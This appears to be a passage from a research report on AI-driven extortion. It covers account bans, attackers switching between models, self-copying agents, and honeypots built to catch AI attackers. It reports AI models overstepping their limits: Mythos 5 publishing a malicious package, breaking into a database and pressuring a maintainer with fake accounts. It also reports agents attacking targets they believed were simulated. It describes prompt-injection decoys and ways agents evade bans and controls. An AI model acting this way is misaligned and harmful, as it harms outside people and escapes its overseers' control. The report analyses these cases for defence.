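No AI company appears to have published the share of banned users who return. The evidence from individual cases is mixed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the Russian case, and the others come from Anthropic.

| User | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| North Korean malware group | Lost two of four new accounts and abandoned the rest |
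| Platform giving virus researchers covert access to AI | Regained access within days of a ban |
| Alibaba, copying Claude's abilities into its own models | Lost nearly 5,000 accounts and quickly switched to a second pool |
| Producer of fake news in Bangladesh | Rotated through 29 accounts |
| Influence operation, probably Russian | Returned after an earlier ban |

These cases don't show how often banned users typically return. Companies publish the most notable ones, and they can count a return only if they recognise the user. A user who doesn't return may also carry on elsewhere. The North Korean group went on to compromise more than 140 victims, according to research that Anthropic cites.

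Some attackers expect to lose their accounts. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* describes malware developers who opened accounts with temporary email addresses and used each account for a single session. Banning an account after its owner has abandoned it achieves very little. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers have automated account creation.

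The effect of bans depends on how long each account lasts and how long the attacker needs to replace it. If an account lasts *L* days and a replacement takes *R* days, the attacker has access for this share of the time:

*L* ÷ (*L* + *R*)

An attacker who keeps each account for 21 days and needs three days to replace it has access 88% of the time. If the company finds each account within a day, that falls to 25%. But an attacker with spare accounts needs almost no time to switch, so faster detection helps much less unless the company can find the spares too.

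Identity checks could make it slower to replace banned accounts. Anthropic can require users to prove who they are when it sees signs of abuse, and it bans those who fail. But the Russian-speaking extortionist had software that could pass automated identity checks on exchanges and marketplaces, and an AI might do the same.

### Moving to another company's model

An attacker banned by one company can try another. The covert platform for virus researchers automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. The Chinese AI company Zhipu wanted to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable. When Fable's safeguards got in the way, Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and one from another American company because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes attackers using different models at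 different points in their work, and Aur0ra's members used models from several companies.

Malware that calls a single hosted model is more fragile. Trend Micro's *The Signs Were There* notes that it "dies the moment the provider revokes the key". But developers can easily get around this by supplying a new key. PROMPTSPY, Android spyware that uses Google's Gemini model, can receive new Gemini keys from its command server while running. Google disabled the accounts and other services behind PROMPTSPY, which is more effective than cancelling one key.

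Companies can limit switching by sharing what they find. Suppose an attacker has access to each of three companies' models 25% of the time, independently of the other two. The attacker can then use at least one of them 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³). If the companies always banned the attacker together, that would fall to 25%.

### Agents made of text files

An AI agent that depends on a hosted model can be very small. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, considers agents built with OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to tools. A few text files totaling about 50 kilobytes hold what makes one such agent different from another. To copy itself, the agent only has to put those files on another server and start OpenClaw there. A compressed copy of the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 28 million times as large as those files.

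The essay describes four ways to stop such agents. Hosting companies can shut down the agents' servers, model companies can block their requests, financial companies can cut off their money, and defenders can exploit security flaws in the software the agents run on. Blocking the requests sounds simplest, because an agent can't plan its next step without a model, whereas a human criminal can keep working by hand after a ban.

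If an AI company bans an agent's account, the agent's owner, or the agent itself, can set it up to use a different model. An ordinary program can make the switch by trying a list of API keys until one works, so the agent doesn't need a working model to do it. An agent that could move between companies and fall back on an open-weight model would survive even if every AI company banned it. Bans might also favour the agents best at switching, because those would be left to make more copies of themselves.

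Early in 2026, the essay's author thought that only the most advanced models could run agents for long periods, which gave a few companies a lot of power over those agents. That power shrinks as open-weight models improve.

An autonomous AI extortionist could therefore be one of two quite different things.

| | Calls a hosted model | Runs its own model files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can cut off its model? | The company hosting it | Nobody, without reaching its machines |
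| Who can read its requests? | Usually the company | Only someone with access to its machines |
| Can a company block a harmful request? | Yes | No |
| What does a copy need? | Small text files and a key | Gigabytes or terabytes of model files |
| What hardware does it need? | An ordinary server | Usually GPUs |

The hosted kind spreads more easily, but unlike the other kind, it sends its requests to an AI company, which could help trace it. A company that recognised one agent could search its records for similar requests and find other copies. It could also give police the internet addresses the requests came from, which might lead to the agent's servers. This would work less well if the agent used a proxy, or an account for which the company had agreed not to keep records.

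### How much does losing a hosted model cost?

An attacker banned from hosted models can switch to open-weight ones, so the ban removes only the advantage that hosted models have. The scores of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, suggest that this advantage is small. It almost matched Claude Opus 5.5 on coding, although Opus 5.5 is not Anthropic's strongest model. Open-weight models seem to lag by some months, but the gap may be wider for long attacks than for coding tests.

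Even that gap may not matter much for extortion. The criminal behind the August 2025 campaign used models that are now more than a year old, and the best open-weight models of late 2026 are almost certainly more capable. Someone repeating that campaign would have to pay for hardware but would not need an account with any AI company.

A ban still makes extortion more expensive and less convenient. It also keeps the newest abilities away from some attackers for a few months, which gives defenders time to fix security flaws that the newest models can find.

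AI companies' failures to keep people off their hosted models may have narrowed the gap. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days. It says Moonshot kept some of the answers and used Claude's reasoning to train its own models. If so, an extortionist running Kimi would benefit from accounts that Anthropic did not block in time.

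### When the company runs the model at fault

OpenAI had no customer to ban when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because it had launched them itself. In principle, such an attack should be easier to stop, because a company can shut down its own agents without a court order and they can't open a new account in someone else's name. But OpenAI's staff could have ended the test after the alarm in June, and they misjudged the danger.

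A company also has more reason to hesitate before stopping its own agents than before banning a suspicious customer. Stopping the agents may ruin an expensive experiment, and strange behavior is often what a test is meant to reveal. A victim such as Hugging Face can block the attack and complain, but it can't shut the agents down.

The company would lose its control if an agent copied the model's files to an outside machine. The agent would then be running its own model, which might be stronger than any the public can download. An agent working inside the company might be able to reach its own model's files, unlike the Claude and GPT agents in Palisade's copying test.

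Banning accounts would also be the wrong remedy if a hosted model itself tended towards extortion, because it might do the same thing in any customer's account. The company would have to retrain the model or withdraw it. Withdrawing it would stop every copy that depended on the company's servers, but honest customers would lose it too, so the company would probably want strong evidence first.

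## Can decoys and deception exploit weaknesses that AI attackers have?

Decoys can still catch AI attackers, but planting instructions for the attacking model to obey, the most distinctive trick of 2024, now works badly. The 2026 models that researchers have tested mostly recognize the trap. A decoy works better if an agent has to reveal something to reach its goal.

### What changes when the intruder is an AI

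A honeypot is a decoy machine that looks worth attacking. Nobody in the company needs to log in to it, so almost any login is a sign of an intruder. Defenders can then watch the intruder's commands, copy the intruder's tools and secure the real machines. A honeytoken is a smaller decoy, such as a fake password in a file that sets off an alarm when somebody tries it.

Decoys work on people because an intruder can't know which machines are real without looking around. An AI has the same problem, so the basic method does not depend on a human weakness.

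AI agents also give defenders some new opportunities. An agent reads everything a server shows it and may follow a prompt injection that a person would ignore. It usually replies faster than a person could type. Each page it reads uses computing time or costs its operator money.

### The first experiments

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, a Palisade Research study, Reworr and Volkov (2024) tried to count the AI hackers on the open internet. They put a deliberately vulnerable server online at ten internet addresses and gave it domain names that sounded like government defence sites. The login banner, the output of common commands and some files contained instructions for a language model. One was to send the command "cat8193" before doing anything else, and another version of the command had to include the name of the first US president. A visitor that complied then got a request for a poem about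 its original purpose, which might have revealed its operator's instructions.

Ordinary attack software can't answer such questions, but a curious person can, so Reworr and Volkov also timed the replies. Their GPT-4o test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Speed alone would not have identified an AI, because most ordinary bots were just as fast.

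In about three months the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight were possible AI agents, or about one in a million. Eight may be an overcount, because the visitor in one of those sessions often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov suspected it was a person playing along. The time limit would also probably have classed a newer agent as human, since JadePuffer's agent took 11 to 19 seconds between steps when it repaired its login in June 2026.

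At about the same time, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, tried to disrupt attacks as well as detect them. Their system, Mantis, adds instructions to a server's replies to make the attacking agent sabotage its own work. In a more aggressive mode, it gets the agent to compromise the attacker's own computer. The researchers hoped that attackers would have to put people back in charge, making attacks more expensive and harder to automate. But they recognised that the defence would depend on whether attackers could get their models to resist these instructions.

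Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, collected a wider range of tricks that exploit a model's biases, its limited memory and the way it splits text into tokens. A defender can use misleading text to hide something valuable, leave honeytokens designed for language models, or send an agent into a loop. The accompanying software inserts such text into a company's network, and the researchers also published 11 practice machines.

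### The same trick in 2026

Some of these researchers have since tested planted instructions on newer models. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built a fake server that offered keys and passwords for electricity substations. Claude Opus 5 and four Chinese models attacked four versions of it, three times each. Two versions contained an "important message" asking the agent to report which model it was. Reworr and Volkov had used the same type of message in 2024, after finding it worked better on GPT-4o than cruder wordings.

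No agent gave its true name in any of the 30 runs with planted text. The researchers excluded nine of those runs from their analysis of the agents' suspicions because the agent had looked up the server's name, which happened to contain the word "trap". In all 21 remaining runs, the agent recognised the text as a prompt injection while attacking, and in 12 of them it went on to call the server a honeypot or trap.

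The planted text had some effect. Agents sent 27 messages to the address it gave, but these were empty, contained placeholders such as "test-model", or gave a false name that the text had supplied. Even an empty message suggests that the visitor can read and follow instructions. Planted text may therefore help to detect an AI, but the 2024 results are a poor guide to how well it would control a current one.

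Five models are a small sample, and an extortionist might use a weaker model. JadePuffer's agent acted on planted text in June 2026. A defender could also write new text that models have not learned to recognise.

Other kinds of deception seem to have worked better. Horizon3.ai's *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) compares 10,962 decisions by 21 AI models with those of 47 human security testers. The company concludes that deception still works on AI, but for different reasons than on people.

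### Making the agent give something away

Pasquini and colleagues had much more success with a version of the server that contained no planted instruction. It used MCP, a standard way for AI agents to connect to outside tools, and required each agent to enter the name of its model in a field before a session could open. Agents gave their true model in 14 of 15 runs, and none treated the field as hostile during the attack.

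In a larger test with 15 models, the agents also gave many false names. An agent running on Grok 4.6 sent 123 requests under 69 differently written names and gave its real one only once. The false names were mostly placeholders and retired models, so the researchers discarded those and took the first plausible name that was left. If no plausible name remained, they compared the agent's writing with samples from known models. The servers had collected plenty of it by requiring risk assessments and similar notes before releasing any keys. Together, the two steps identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs.

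Another decoy identified the agent's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. It held one request open for 150 seconds and recorded when the harness timed out. It also showed the agent fake credentials, which some harnesses partly hide from the model. Using these and similar clues, it identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs.

An attacker can tell its agents to lie about which model they are. When the researchers told six models to give a particular false name, the agents did so in 92% of runs, and the combined method's accuracy fell to 8%. But their writing still pointed to the right model in 77% of runs. Accuracy recovered to 79% when the researchers believed a name only if they had writing samples for that model. An attacker might also use a second model to rewrite everything its agents write, which the researchers did not test.

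If the model is hosted, a defender who knows its name knows which company to ask for a ban. The combination of model and harness might also help defenders link several attacks.

### Models that took real targets for fake ones

A honeypot works if an attacker mistakes a fake system for a real one. In several incidents in 2026, AI models instead mistook real systems for fake ones.

Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left it on. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

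Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. Fresh copies of the model were much more likely to conclude that the system was real when Anthropic showed them individual pieces of that evidence. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model stopped only if those signs were unambiguous. In several places, it had noted that its next step would work whether the target was real or simulated.

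Other Anthropic models made different mistakes. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing its surroundings and concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it lacked permission.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026, during a test in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

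Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that attack at AISI without internet access. On a long task, an agent periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers made up to 16 edits to this summary, each saying or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually agreed, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. Yet the edits did not lower its attack rate, and it attacked in every run that had all 16. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

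The maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many real programmers use. Mythos 5 often decided that the exercise's designers had planted the file, and took this as a sign that the maintainer was an intended target. An agent may therefore attack something because it looks like bait, if it thinks the bait is part of its task.

### Would suspicion make an agent stop?

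The answer depends on what the agent suspects. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated security challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and how often it wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Said results were fabricated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
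| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra usually judged its surroundings to be fake, but it still attacked in about a third of runs. An agent that makes this judgment may continue because it expects to do no harm.

When models suspected a test of their conduct, this generally led them not to attack. The newer Anthropic models suspected a test more often than Mythos 5 did, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether those models are better behaved or just better at spotting tests. In Anthropic's own replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

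A misaligned AI that was still hiding its aims from its developer might also stop if it suspected a test. An escaped extortionist would not be trying to pass a test, so it would care more about how the decoy might harm it. The agents that recognised the fake substation server kept attacking, but researchers had given them the task, and they faced no consequences for getting caught.

Suppose an extortionist thinks there is a probability *p* that a target is a decoy. A real target would be worth *V* on average, continuing the attack costs *c*, and attacking a decoy would lose it a further *L* by exposing its tools and servers. It should continue if

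(1 − *p*) × *V* > *c* + *p* × *L*

If 5% of victims pay a ransom of about $60,000, *V* is $3,000. If *c* is $25 and *L* is $1,000, the extortionist should continue until it is about 74% sure that the target is a decoy. If exposure would instead cost it $50,000 (*L*), it should leave once it is about 6% sure. An extortionist that reused servers for many attacks would therefore have to be much more cautious than one that used new servers each time.

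A cautious extortionist would be harder to study in a decoy, but it might be easier to scare away from real systems. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an AI hacking tool called Rouxii identified 97% of open-source honeypots with a list of clues to look for and 19% without one. A company could put some of those clues on its real servers, but this would protect them only until attackers learned that real companies do it.

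### Delay and alarms

Some newer decoys are designed mainly to waste an agent's time. AgentSnare adds fake files and services during an attack, based on what the agent has done so far. AgentTrap gives the agent a series of fake replies that build on one another. Both are meant to keep the agent away from the real target.

Decoys are unlikely to make extortion unprofitable just by wasting an attacker's time. *Honeyval* (2026), a framework for testing honeypots against hacking agents, caps each agent's spending at $10 per run. Suppose an extortionist meets nine decoys for every real company and spends $10 on each decoy. If it also spends $25 on each real company, as the card thief's agents did, its total cost per real company rises from $25 to $115. But if 1% of those companies paid the 2025 median ransom of $59,565, it would still take in an average of about $596 per company.

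Elaborate decoys can be expensive for defenders too. *Honeyval* also tests honeypots in which a language model writes the replies, and it gives them the same $10 limit. If both sides spend equally, the defender gains no financial advantage. A decoy that returns fixed text is much cheaper to run, though probably easier to recognise.

Decoys are more useful as alarms. Suppose a company's network has 20 machines, five of them decoys, and an agent that can't tell them apart tries six at random. It has about an 87% chance of trying at least one decoy. Even an agent that can recognise a decoy will set off the alarm if it has to log in to do so.

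The company then has to react quickly, because an agent as fast as JadePuffer's might finish its attack before anyone reads the alert. An alarm that automatically disconnects the machine the login came from would be fast enough, but it would also make false alarms more disruptive.

### The risk to honest agents

Honeypots used to produce few false alarms because honest people had no reason to visit them, but honest AI agents may be less predictable. A company assistant searching for a document might open a decoy file, or try a fake password it found there. If a company runs 50 agents and each has a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm in a given week, the chance of at least one that week is about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

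The company could give its agents a list of decoys to avoid, but an intruder might find the list. A safer option would be for the alarm system to store a record of which agents are honest and for a person to check their visits to decoys. An attacker who took over one of those agents could still go undetected.

Planted instructions are riskier than alarms because they can change what a legitimate agent does. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes how a malicious website could detect AI agents and show them text that human visitors never see, turning the agents against their own users. A defender who planted a command to delete files would be using much the same method, and a customer's assistant might follow it. Defenders can reduce this risk by planting instructions only inside decoys and asking for something harmless, such as a model's name.

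Mantis's more aggressive mode is harder to justify. Criminals sometimes run their agents on hacked servers, so an instruction meant to damage the attacker's machine might damage an innocent company's. A private company would have even less legal authority than the police to cause such damage.

### Which weaknesses would last?

AI models will probably keep becoming less likely to obey planted text. AI companies train models to resist it because criminals can use it against ordinary users' agents, and the companies can't easily make an exception for text written by defenders. The four Chinese models in the substation test recognised the planted text as readily as Claude did. Extortionists using old or small models may remain vulnerable for longer.

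Mythos 5's tendency to dismiss evidence may also be largely limited to one generation of models. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally decreased across its released models, and that more alignment training reduced it in a test. A tendency to treat real systems as fake is of little use to defenders anyway, because it led Mythos 5 to attack real people.

A model's writing style may be a longer-lasting clue, because it stays recognisable even when the model is told to hide its name. Defenders would need samples from each new model, but Pasquini and colleagues' method can add new models without retraining. In an early deployment on the internet, one of their decoys recorded an attack by DeepSeek-V4.1, a model they had not included in their tests.

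Some researchers call deception a "depreciating asset" because each trick loses value once attackers know about it, so they use AI to make new decoys. One agent designs a decoy, other agents attack it, and the system asks the attacking agents whether they thought it was a honeypot. Another agent uses their answers to improve the design. Real attackers could use a similar process to get better at spotting decoys, so neither side has an obvious long-term advantage.

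The most lasting weakness is that any intruder has to learn about a network from the network itself, which the defender controls. A more capable AI would check more carefully before acting, but many checks leave traces. If it ran many copies of itself, one that recognised a decoy could warn the rest within seconds. One agent in the substation test included such a warning to other agents in its report. Defenders would therefore need decoys that differ from one another, so that recognising one did not expose them all.
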